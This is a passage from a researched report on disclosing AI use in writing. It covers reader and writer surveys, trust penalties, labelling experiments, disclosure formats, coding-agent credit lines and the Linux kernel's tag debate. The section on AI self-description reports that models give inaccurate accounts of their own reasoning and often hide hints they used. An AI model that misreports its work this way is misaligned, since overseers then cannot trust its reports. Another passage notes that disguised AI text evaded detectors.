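Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 Americans a more direct question. Each read a description of one piece of AI-assisted writing, from the position of either its writer or its reader, and said whether the writer needed to disclose the AI use. The researchers varied the purpose of the text and four facts about how the writer had worked:

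- Whether she could have written something comparable without AI. If she could, the odds that people called disclosure necessary roughly halved.
- Whether she copied the AI's text directly into the final version. This multiplied the odds by about 2.6.
- Whether she steered the AI towards a specific goal or let it lead. Readers and writers reacted differently to this.
- How much effort she put in. This made no significant difference, and neither did the purpose of the text.

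Fang and colleagues report that, overall, writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. Because of how they built their statistical model, that figure only applies to a writer who let the AI lead and scored low on the other three facts. For a writer who steered the AI closely, the model's coefficients imply almost no difference between writers and readers.

Close steering of the AI cut readers' odds of wanting a disclosure by about 71% and slightly raised writers' odds, though the increase could be due to chance. So the two groups disagree most about the texts that the AI shaped most. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers take too much credit for good results and underestimate the AI's part.

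The council reporter decided what the story was before the assistant was involved, which should make readers less insistent on a disclosure. But the newspaper used the assistant's English directly, and if she could not have written it herself, that would be a reason to disclose.

The finding about effort seems to conflict with Pachal's view that critics of the Druckenmiller column objected to how little work had gone into it, but people may resent a lazy text without thinking a label should report laziness. All of these answers concern imaginary texts, though, and the participants playing writers risked nothing by saying yes. Fang and colleagues expect the real gap to be wider.

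### What authors forget

Even an author willing to disclose AI use has to remember what the AI did. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people in Britain and the US think up 40 short solutions to problems such as ocean plastic, then write a sentence about each. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants reread the sentences and said whether each idea had been theirs alone.

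| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

When people had written up a chatbot's idea in their own words, they correctly identified whose idea it was only 37.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and usually remembered it as their own. They also credited the chatbot with about a third of their own ideas that it had put into a sentence. They overestimated their accuracy on ideas by 12%.

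Real authors may do better, because the parts of an article that somebody worked on for a week are easier to keep apart than forty three-word ideas from one sitting. The reporter would probably not forget that an assistant had translated her story, but she might well forget that it had suggested the angle. A scholar who fills in a declaration months after the work could sign a false one in good faith. Notes made at the time would help her avoid this, but a stricter rule or a heavier penalty would not.

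### The price of admitting it

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how disclosing AI use affects trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's account of the work, reports that trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Participants who knew AI well and used it often reacted the same way.

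Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said that they had used it only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to a feeling that AI use is less legitimate. In their experiments, trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector.

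Together these findings give a writer a simple calculation. Let D be the penalty for disclosing, C the penalty if somebody exposes her after she has kept quiet, and p the chance of exposure. If she weighs only cost, she discloses when

$$D < p \times C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{D}{C}$$

Suppose an author loses 10 points of readers' trust by disclosing AI use and 40 if she hides it and is found out. Disclosing then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of being found out is above 25%. At 20%, she loses only 8 points on average by hiding it, so she stays silent.

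The 10 and 40 are invented. Schilke and Reimann found that C is larger than D, but Ober gives no figure for exposure, and the result depends heavily on how much larger C is. If exposure harms an author only one and a half times as much as disclosure, the chance of being found out must exceed 67% for disclosure to be the better choice.

The chance of being caught is often tiny. In the experiment by Karr and colleagues, more than 96% of the AI-written abstracts that a humaniser had disguised got past both detectors. If detection were the only risk, a student who disguised her text would have less than a 4% chance of being caught, so exposure would have to be at least 25 times as bad for her as admitting AI use to make disclosure the better choice. A reporter who pastes in a watermarked translation is much easier to catch, at least for anyone with access to the detector. The rule therefore puts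 the most pressure on people who aren't trying to hide anything.

Most people consider more than what they stand to lose. In the study by Fang and colleagues, participants who highly valued transparency and honesty were much more likely to call disclosure necessary. If honesty is worth h points to the writer, the threshold falls to (D − h)/C, so an h of 5 lowers the 25% in the example to 12.5%.

An institution can change any of these quantities. Raising C is the easiest to announce, but it also increases the harm to people whom a detector wrongly accuses. Raising p requires logs or reliable marks. Schilke and Reimann recommend lowering D by making AI use normal and legitimate at work, and this has some support. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine learning experts judged research summaries, and disclosing a language model's involvement increased their trust and their ratings of quality. Many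 of these experts believed strongly in disclosure, and without it they focused on looking for supposed AI words such as "delve". For such an audience D is negative, and a writer gains by disclosing even if nobody could catch her. Mathematicians may be in a similar position, which would help explain why they declare AI use so much more than other scholars.

Schilke and Reimann write in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that it is still unclear whether the general penalty will fade as AI becomes ordinary.

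### What readers think "AI-generated" means

Writers who disclose AI use depend on how readers interpret the label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments in which 4,976 people in the US and Britain saw news headlines, some labelled "AI-generated". The label lowered the headlines' perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

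To find the reason, the second experiment gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated" first, according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated*. In the weakest definition, AI had only improved clarity and style, and in the strongest it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Participants became sceptical if they had read the strongest definition or none at all, so without an explanation people assume that AI did everything without supervision.

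The council newspaper would invite this misreading if it put "AI-generated" on the article. It is reasonable for readers to be more careful when they see that label, because Russell and colleagues found false claims far more often in newspaper articles that their detector labelled AI-generated than in those it labelled human. But readers would be mistaken to extend that caution to a reporter's checked work just because it carries the same label.

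*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) repeated the basic test on a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Most such studies use volunteers from online panels. Participants read an article about universal basic income on a page resembling the BBC's website. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy, but changed neither support for the policy nor general concern about misinformation.

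The label hurt less among participants who had first read a short text about how AI can write news. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. These participants may already have been suspicious of the unlabelled article, so they learned less from the label. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when 53% of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, and the result could be different now.

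### What a label does to content without one

Labels may also change how people see the posts that have none. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), the study of unlabelled images that Koltermann described, tested this with 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Participants judged 24 simulated social media posts. Twelve had true captions and twelve had false ones, and each set had six human-made pictures and six AI-generated ones. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on the AI images, and one saw a third of the posts wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

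As lawmakers hope, people believed false claims less when the AI image beside them had a label, but they also believed *true* claims less when the image was labeled. False claims illustrated with ordinary photographs became more believable once labels were in use. Labeling AI images would therefore make old photographs with false captions, a common kind of misinformation, more convincing.

The set-up may have exaggerated this. The researchers asked participants to find false claims and told them the platform flagged AI images, which invites people to treat the flag as a clue to the truth. Few people scroll through Instagram looking for false claims. On the other hand, every AI image in the correctly labelled group was labelled, whereas Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on only a third of the deepfakes they examined. On a real platform, most fakes would also gain the credibility that comes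 from having no label.

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang found that labelling AI-generated posts made the false ones more credible and the accurate ones less credible, the reverse of what they had predicted. Their 433 Chinese participants each rated eight posts about health and food, four accurate and four false, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Some posts carried a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

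One possible explanation is that a label makes people less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang chose accurate posts that had seemed credible in a pretest and false ones that hadn't, so a loss of confidence would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale. The study used only four false posts on a few health topics, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

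A newspaper could face the same problem on a smaller scale if it labelled only the summary of the council article. Readers might then trust the unlabelled photograph more than they otherwise would, even though the car has been removed from it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments have found that labels have very little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,500 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author (Stanford HAI, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, 2025). The label changed whom participants thought the author was, but it had no significant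 effect on their support for the policy, how accurate they judged the argument to be, or their willingness to share it. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, 92% said they believed the label, so they had not simply ignored it.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with news images. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, they showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, labelled or not. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and participants had poor recall of where the picture came from.

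| Experiment | What the label was on | What changed | What did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | Accuracy and sharing fell | No exception for true or human-written headlines |
| Wang and colleagues | A news article on a policy | Accuracy and interest fell slightly | Support for the policy |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | AI images in posts | Belief fell for labelled posts and rose for false posts with human-made images | |
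| Lin and Zhang | Health posts | Accurate posts lost credibility, false ones gained it | |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | Who readers thought the author was | Support, accuracy and sharing |
| Adena and colleagues | News images | Little | Demand for the newsletter |

Much of the disagreement between studies arises because they measured different things. Asking people about accuracy right after they see a label encourages them to take the label into account. Support for a policy depends on the argument and on people's earlier views, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Gallegos and colleagues found that a label changed it. The largest penalties, in the Arizona experiments, are for trust in the *person* who disclosed. This is a judgement of character, so readers can trust the person less without doubting the facts. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment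 in which people found AI-labelled articles less trustworthy even though they rated them accurate and fair.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the subject. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes another experiment, in which labelling news as AI-generated reduced people's willingness to share it only when it was political. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that are neither widely discussed nor highly polarising. In advertising, disclosure has both helped and hurt, according to *Uneven Use*.

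The wording of the labels probably explains some of the rest. "Expert AI model" implies competence, "generated by ChatGPT" names a familiar product, and "detected as being generated by AI" sounds like an accusation. Sample size could explain the conflicting results on accuracy. Gallegos and colleagues had about 500 people for each version of the label, and Wang and colleagues had about 1,900, so the smaller experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one in the British study.

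### Labels for work that is only partly AI

Nearly all of these labels said that AI had written the whole text, and for most of the texts this was true. Far fewer experiments have tested labels saying that AI did some of the work, which is the kind the council newspaper needs to know about.

Studies disagree on whether readers mind when AI has only edited a text. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, people who understood that AI had only improved the style were no more sceptical of a headline than people who saw no label. In the Arizona experiments, saying "only for proofreading" still reduced trust, and an earlier study found that readers think writers who use AI for editing have less ownership of their text. These results may be compatible, because learning that AI polished a text gives readers little reason to doubt its facts but can still lower their opinion of the writer.

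*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared one-line and detailed notes about AI use in news writing. The Social Science Research Council reports that only the detailed notes reduced trust, but both kinds made readers check sources more often, especially the detailed ones. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted a short note with details available on request.

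Readers' extra checking makes their loss of trust look less like a misreading. A reader who learns that an assistant chose what went into a summary has good reason to look at the full article. But subscriptions fell in the same pattern as trust, so an editor who worries about losing subscribers has a reason to keep the disclosure note vague.

None of these studies tested a label for machine translation, or one that assigned different parts of an article to different authors. Labels are meant to inform readers, but most of the experiments measure trust, and readers can trust an article while being wrong about who wrote it.

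Researchers could use the council article to test how well readers understand different labels: "AI-generated", "AI modified", and "Translated from Portuguese by AI, which also wrote the summary; checked by an editor". They could then ask readers to say who interviewed the councillors, who decided what the summary left out, and whom to contact about an error. The best label would be the one that led to the most correct answers, even if readers trusted another label more.

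## Statements that say what the machine did

An editor can write "Translated from Portuguese by AI, which also wrote the summary" for one article, but software can't easily sort thousands of pages by sentences like that. Authors who write their own statements are also often vague. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* gives "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" as an example of a statement that is often true but weak. Several groups have therefore designed formats that have authors choose from fixed answers.

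### Marking parts of a web page

A news page may include an AI-written summary alongside a reporter's own investigation. The IETF's *AI-Disclosure Header* (2025), a draft from an internet standards body for a line that a server sends with each page, applies to the whole page, so it can't distinguish the two. In January 2026 David Weekly proposed marking individual elements instead, such as a section, sidebar or paragraph. A volunteer group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, took up the idea.

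The W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* defines an attribute, `ai-disclosure`, that an author can attach to any element of a page, and a matching tag for the page as a whole. Optional attributes can name the model and its provider and link to the prompt. Weekly's four values correspond to the degrees of AI involvement that the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group set out to describe:

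| Value | Degree of AI involvement |
| --- | --- |
| `none` | A person wrote it |
| `ai-assisted` | A person wrote it with AI help |
| `ai-generated` | AI wrote it and a person reviewed it |
| `autonomous` | AI produced it without human oversight |

An element without a value inherits one from the element around it. The town-council page might look like this:

```html
<article ai-disclosure="ai-assisted">
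  <p ai-disclosure="ai-generated">The summary</p>
  <p>The translated report</p>
</article>
```

The report has no value of its own, so it counts as "ai-assisted". This saves the newspaper from marking every paragraph, but it can also attach a declaration that nobody considered. In the draft, marking text "ai-assisted" means declaring that a human reviewed it. If publishing software later inserted a machine-written introduction without a value, the introduction would inherit that declaration although nobody had read it. If the newspaper had marked the article "none", the introduction would pass as human work.

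Even when somebody did review the text, this one-word value doesn't show who did so or what they checked, so a publisher would need further evidence that it qualified for the EU's editorial exemption.

The translated report could reasonably go under either middle value, because the reporter is its author but the assistant chose every English word. A web developer raises a similar question on the blog shkspr.mobi about text that a person writes and a machine edits. The IETF draft has a more useful test for translations, which is whether the underlying content came from a person or from AI. The report would be "ai-modified" by that test.

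The W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group calls its text a proposed final report, but it remains a draft until members approve it. The group scheduled a vote for 5 October 2026. Approval would change little for readers. W3C hosts such groups without endorsing their work, and publishing the report would not add the attribute to the HTML standard or require browsers to support it. Browsers ignore attributes they don't recognise, so readers would see nothing unless the website displayed the value itself.

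Some websites already use the same tag name with different values. A module for Drupal, a program for running websites, writes an `ai-disclosure` tag from its own list of grades. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026), which explains the module, is on a page graded "ai_translated", a role missing from the W3C values. Drupal's *What machines see* shows another grade for summaries. But the tag holds only one grade per page, so the council article would probably need a vaguer one, such as Drupal's "Partly AI assisted". The W3C format records where AI worked but not what it did. The Drupal tag can record the kind of work, but only for the page as a whole.

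### Six questions about each passage

In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Geraldo Xexéo of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro proposes that authors answer several separate questions, which he calls facets. They can answer them for a whole document, a section or a single paragraph.

| Facet | What it records | Levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form (F) | How far AI changed an existing text | 0 not at all, 1 spelling, 2 grammar, 3 local style, 4 overall structure |
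| Generation (G) | How the passage came about | 0 a person wrote it, 1 autocomplete, 2 simple prompt, 3 detailed prompt, 4 long conversation, 5 multi-step pipeline |
| Evaluation (E) | Who checked it | 0 nobody, 1 software only, 2 a person in part, 3 a person in full, 4 several stages or independent reviewers |
| Intent (I) | Why the author used AI | 0 no use or unspecified, 1 correction, 2 transforming existing text, 3 new content, 4 ideas or framing |
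| Control (C) | Who directed the work | 0 the person, 1 AI within narrow limits, 2 a person guiding AI, 3 mostly AI with human approval, 4 a largely automatic process |
| Traceability (T) | Whether anyone could reconstruct it | 0 no record, 1 informal notes, 2 some prompts, 3 full logs and drafts, 4 independently verifiable record |

The core model contains only form, generation and evaluation. Xexéo adds the other three for work that needs closer scrutiny. Generation and evaluation have separate scores. A single scale would treat a polished paragraph that nobody checked as less of a concern than a machine-drafted paragraph that an expert checked line by line. The intent score can also record help that doesn't show in the wording. For example, a scholar who took her argument from a model but wrote every sentence herself would report I4.

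The core model describes the council article poorly. Form has no level for translation, so F0 seems closest. The assistant produced the English from a simple request, which is G2, and the editor read everything, so the evaluation is E3. The summary gets the same code, as would an article that the assistant invented from a one-line prompt and an editor then checked.

Intent separates the invented article, which is new content (I3), from the translation and the summary, which Xexéo puts under I2. Control might separate those two, if the newspaper decided that the assistant had translated within narrow limits (C1) but had mostly determined the content of the summary (C3).

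### IBM's questionnaire

IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* presents the AI Attribution Toolkit, which is modelled on Creative Commons, the standard licences that set out how people may reuse a work. Authors fill in a questionnaire about how they divided the work with the AI, which tasks the AI performed, and who checked and signed off the result.

The toolkit turns the answers into a short or long statement that the author can attach. The prompts also cover the type of AI system and how much a person modified or selected its output, according to a description on the forum of the open-education organisation OE Global. IBM built the toolkit after the survey in which employees gave an AI very different amounts of credit for correcting grammar and for turning notes into prose.

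The reporter would struggle to answer the toolkit's question about relative work for the council article. As with word share, the answer depends on whether the translation counts as hers, and a word count leaves out her interviews. The questions about contributions and approval are easier, and the toolkit lets her answer both honestly. Its designers accept that some cases won't fit.

The table shows the article in each format. The codes assume that the newspaper kept its prompts. The IBM row gives the answers in plain words.

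| Format | The council article | What it keeps | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W3C draft | Report "ai-assisted", summary "ai-generated" | Which part AI wrote | The translation, and the edit to the photograph |
| Drupal tag | "Partly AI assisted" | That AI did only part of the work | Which part, and what AI did |
| Core facets | Report and summary both F0, G2, E3 | The human review | The difference between translating, summarising and inventing |
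| All six facets | Report F0, G2, E3, I2, C1, T2; summary the same but C3 | Who directed each part, and that some prompts survive | The translation, and the photograph |
| IBM's toolkit | A person did most of the work; AI translated and summarised; the editor approved it | The tasks, and who approved the result | The boundaries between the parts, unless each gets a statement |
| One sentence | "AI translated this article from the reporter's Portuguese, wrote the summary and removed a parked car from the photograph." | All three tasks, and where AI did them | Who checked the work, and values that software can sort |

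The photograph fits badly in most of these formats because their designers had text in mind. C2PA's AI-disclosure assertion suits it better.

### Four demands on a format

A disclosure should be easy for an ordinary author to fill in, quick for a reader to understand, and possible for someone else to verify, and it should stay with the work when people copy it. No format here meets all four requirements.

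Rating just the report and the summary on all six facets takes 12 decisions, and the levels are hard to apply consistently. An AI system drafted Xexéo's paper over a long conversation with him, and he rates its traceability T2 in one section and T3 in another. He also gives it E3, full human review, because he reviewed its structure and main claims, but E3 is defined as covering the entire text. He warns that more facets can bring inconsistency, fatigue and false precision, and asks researchers to test whether different people would code the same writing process the same way. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

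KPU's *AI Declaration Statement* is a longer form that a Canadian university recommends to authors of open textbooks. Authors complete a self-assessment for each category of AI use, choose an overall label and list every tool with its version and date. The form adapts a framework by Kari Weaver of the University of Waterloo that does have a separate category for translation.

The best evidence that such forms can work comes from DAISY, a disclosure form for academic writing that its developers designed and evaluated with authors. According to Xexéo, the results show that a structured form can make disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable. Authors who publish in several places may still have to learn several forms. STM, a publishers' association, is working with COPE and two international science bodies on one reporting standard for research, according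 to its *AI disclosure in research*.

An easier form doesn't remove people's reluctance to disclose. When IBM asked its software developers to tag code they had written with an AI assistant's help, a much simpler task than any of these, many hesitated, and some said they would be embarrassed if colleagues knew they had used one. IBM leaves open whether its toolkit will make people more willing to disclose.

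Readers would need a legend to understand "F0, G2, E3". Xexéo suggests having software expand the codes into sentences, but for the council report one of those sentences would presumably state that AI generated the text from a simple prompt. Although the code would be correct, a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a chatbot had made up the story.

Nobody appears to have tested whether readers understand the W3C values, the facets or IBM's statements. The closest evidence is the experiment on one-line and detailed notes in news and the user tests of the EU's icons, but participants in those studies weren't asked to work out who had done what. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* reports that reactions vary with the audience, the context, and the kind and amount of AI use, so a format that works for mathematicians could fail with newspaper readers.

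#### Verifying and copying

All of these formats rely on the author to be truthful. Weekly contrasts his voluntary declarations with C2PA's cryptographic verification, and IBM describes its toolkit as working on the honour system. The faceted model records how much evidence exists, but the author supplies that rating too.

Signing a declaration helps only a little. Pagano describes Drupal modules, one of which reads the signature in an uploaded image and proposes a grade. The editor chooses the final grade, and another module signs the published copies with that grade included. A reader could then confirm that the declaration came from the newspaper and had not changed since, but not that the editor had chosen the right grade.

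Automatic records would be stronger. In *CreditMap*, Bansal and Gangwani describe software they built that logs contributions by intercepting requests to language models. It links the entries so that later tampering can be detected. In 45 recorded sessions, it captured an average of 6.7 different roles, compared with 4.7 for CRediT, the standard list of contributor roles that many journals use for human co-authors. But like Grammarly's logs, it presumably can't record help that never passes through it, such as text read off a phone.

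Copying separates most of these declarations from the work. The W3C attribute is part of the page's code, so it disappears when somebody pastes the summary into an email as plain text. According to Drupal's documentation, the data its module adds to a page is lost when someone saves the image. A sentence or facet code in the text itself lasts longer, if the person copying the passage includes it. The newspaper could make that more likely by starting the summary with "AI summary".

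A label can also disappear when nobody has copied the text. Joseph (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Labels in Drupal*, tested the Drupal module on a site that used a particular kind of page template. The machine-readable disclosure stayed in the page, but the visible label disappeared. Adding the module's compact label to the template brought it back. An editor who had filled in the form correctly might not have noticed that readers couldn't see the label.

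### Who does the extra work

The strongest practical objection to detailed formats is that they burden only honest authors. The reporter makes a dozen decisions about an article she wrote herself, while a student who has disguised a generated essay selects "none". The reporter may also lose some readers' trust by answering truthfully. When Weekly proposed his attribute, Fabien Gandon of the French research institute Inria asked what incentive publishers would have to use it, apart from EU regulation, and Weekly's format does need such an incentive.

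In Xexéo's summary, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini would reduce the burden by requiring disclosure only when the AI use is intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. The reporter would not have to declare a spelling correction, but somebody would still have to decide what is significant, and newsrooms have shown how much discretion that leaves.

A better reply is that a useful disclosure can be one sentence long. The sentence in the table has 19 words and names every task AI performed in the council article. The reporter can write it without learning a vocabulary or estimating a percentage, and readers can understand it without a legend. If she also read the English against her Portuguese, she could add four words, "I checked the translation", to cover the step that the editor could not check.

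The student could still lie in the sentence, or in six facets, but a specific claim is easier to investigate than a vague one. If the newspaper states that AI translated the reporter's Portuguese, an editor can ask to see the Portuguese. "AI-assisted" gives her much less to ask for, because it could describe almost any article.

A one-sentence statement is too short for some works. A mathematical paper may need the separate accounts of formulation, solution, verification and articulation that Tian and Narayanan propose. A thesis that a student wrote over two years with an AI assistant might need a page, and she would probably have forgotten much of what belonged on it. He and Do (2025) want co-writing tools to show in finer detail who contributed what and to give users control over the credit. The software would then do some of the record-keeping, and the student would decide which entries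 a reader needs.

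## How an AI assistant should describe its own share

The reporter could also ask the assistant to write the disclosure, since it took part in the work, can draft a sentence in seconds, and has no byline to protect. But the assistant saw only part of the work on the article.

### What the assistant can know

A model answers from its context, the text that the software supplies for each reply. This usually includes the current conversation and any files the user attached, and some products add notes saved from earlier sessions. For the council article, that leaves large gaps:

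| Question | What the assistant knows from the conversation |
| --- | --- |
| Who translated the article and wrote the summary? | It did both |
| Who wrote the Portuguese text? | Only that the user pasted it in |
| Did anybody alter the photograph? | Nothing, not even that there is a photograph |
| Did the editor rewrite anything? | Nothing, unless somebody shows it the published version |
| Did the reporter use AI anywhere else? | Nothing |

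The Portuguese text is the easiest of these to get wrong. The assistant can't tell from the 600 words it received whether the reporter wrote them herself or drafted them with a different chatbot, so it can truthfully say that it translated a text she supplied, but not that she wrote it.

An AI assistant can learn more about its share of the work from files and revision histories, but only what earlier contributors recorded. If a model wrote part of a program last month and the developer saved it under her own name, the same model reading the project's history today would find her name on that code and no evidence of its own contribution. Some tools also replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary, so an assistant can lose track of who suggested what within a single job.

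### Whether a model recognises its own writing

A model that knew its own style well enough could fill some of these gaps, but the evidence that models can recognize their own writing is mixed at best. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models pairs of summaries of the same news article and asked each model to pick its own. GPT-4 was right nearly three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of naming the model that wrote a text. Only four of the ten models tested ever named themselves, accuracy was rarely better than chance, and most guesses went to the GPT and Claude families.

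Newer models may do better than these. But even perfect recognition of a style would not show who wrote the council article, because every copy of a model has the same style. A model that correctly identified a passage as typical of itself would still have no way to determine whether it had written the passage for this reporter, for somebody else, or not at all.

Models also give unreliable accounts of how they did something. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into questions.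 When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%.

An assistant's account of what it did deserves more trust than its account of why. For example, after summarizing an article, it can compare the two texts and report that it left out a vote on parking, but its explanation for the omission may be a plausible story made up afterwards. A good self-description therefore keeps to things that someone could check against the conversation.

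### The credit lines that coding agents add

Software developers have the most experience with machine-written disclosures because their tools produce them automatically. Developers usually store a project's history as commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with an author and a short message. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) explains that a line beginning "Co-authored-by:" at the end of the message credits another contributor. The convention grew out of pair programming, where two people write code together. The main hosting sites display these credits.

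Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default adds a credit line for Claude to the commits it makes. Crush, a smaller agent, also adds a credit line by default, according to its documentation. OpenAI's Codex left no trace in the commit history until early 2026, when it gained a setting for a credit line. The same change made in 2025 could therefore look like joint work if the developer had used Claude Code and like purely human work if she had used Codex.

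Developers can quickly turn off the lines that credit Claude Code. According to a guide on the site VelvetShark, the setting `"attribution": false` removes the commit credit, the "Generated with Claude Code" line in pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes) and the session link that the tool sometimes adds. Versions before 2.1.281 reject the setting and ignore the developer's whole settings file, so their users have to blank out each line separately. A missing line can mean that a person wrote the code, that somebody switched the credit off, or that the developer used another tool.

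#### Why a typo and a feature get the same line

The agent adds the credit line when it saves the commit, so the credit shows who saved the work, regardless of how much the agent wrote. The credit is the same for correcting one misspelled word as for writing 2,000 lines of code. A commit will normally have no credit line if the agent writes the code but the developer saves it herself, and will normally have one if she writes everything by hand and asks the agent only to save it.

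"Co-author" also overstates the contribution of a tool that fixed a typo and understates that of an agent that made the changes and wrote the commit message. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) objects to listing the developer as the author in the second case and recommends listing Claude instead. That would be more accurate about origin, but colleagues who find a bug two years later also use the author's name to find somebody to ask, and Claude won't remember the session.

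### The Linux kernel's changing rule

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and Android phones, argued about a line like this for much of 2026 and changed their rule twice. Their first version, in force by early 2026, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and the exact model version. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for the tag on the project's mailing list. Developers could find the code a model had helped write if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if it turned out to produce some type of security flaw more often. He would not predict that the tag would ever prove useful for either purpose.

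Others thought the model names were free advertising. In July Corbet circulated a patch (a proposed change) by Christian Brauner that reduced the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", and the Linux kernel documentation adopted that form.

#### What a bare tag leaves out

The short tag didn't help reviewers much. David Hildenbrand (2026), a maintainer (someone who reviews and accepts changes to part of the kernel), wrote that without the tag he was clueless whether and how a contributor had used a model, and that with it he was still clueless how. Boris Burkov (2026) asked which kinds of help needed the tag at all, and listed seven:

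| How the developer used the model | Burkov's own practice or view |
| --- | --- |
| Had it write the whole patch from one request | Tag |
| Had it write the patch, then carefully reviewed every line | Tag |
| Explored possible designs with it, then wrote the patch by hand | No tag so far |
| Used it to track down a bug, then wrote the fix by hand | No tag so far |
| Had it review a finished patch | No tag so far |
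| Used it to research existing code | No tag needed |
| Learned something from the AI overview in a Google search | No tag needed |

He thought tagging the middle three would put the label on nearly every patch and make it meaningless. A worse problem is that the first two rows of his list get the same tag, even though they are the two a reviewer most needs to tell apart.

Some developers proposed recording the AI's role instead. Konstantin Ryabitsev had taught his agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]" and said this was easy to do with an instruction file. Brauner (2026) quotes another developer's suggestions, which range from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". The last is a joke, but a tag admitting that the submitter doesn't understand the code would be the most useful of them. Brauner wanted to drop the kernel-wide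 rule and let each part of the project set its own.

#### Dropping the requirement

In October the annual Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to end the requirement. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports the count behind the decision, which the news site LWN compiled. About 10% of changes in one development cycle carried the tag (1,884 of 18,533). Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use for fear of a backlash. Dave Airlie, a maintainer, guessed that about 90% of contributors now used language models. At least one maintainer had also been deleting the tags before accepting patches, so the count understates how many people disclosed.

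Nobody knows what share of the patches involved AI, but on almost any assumption, a missing tag would have been weak evidence that a patch was written without it. If the true share was half, about 9,270 patches had AI help and 7,380 of those had no tag. Those 7,380 would make up 44% of all untagged patches.

Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed to set expectations, even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied sarcastically that developers should then stop using compilers, the programs that turn readable code into machine instructions. Torvalds asks only that contributors understand what they submit. His comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a compiler carries out the developer's instructions, while a language model may decide what they should be.

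The current Linux kernel documentation no longer includes the requirement. AI agents still must not add "Signed-off-by", the line in which a contributor certifies their right to submit the code, and a human must review all generated code and take full responsibility for it. Maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the accompanying cover letter rather than the permanent change log.

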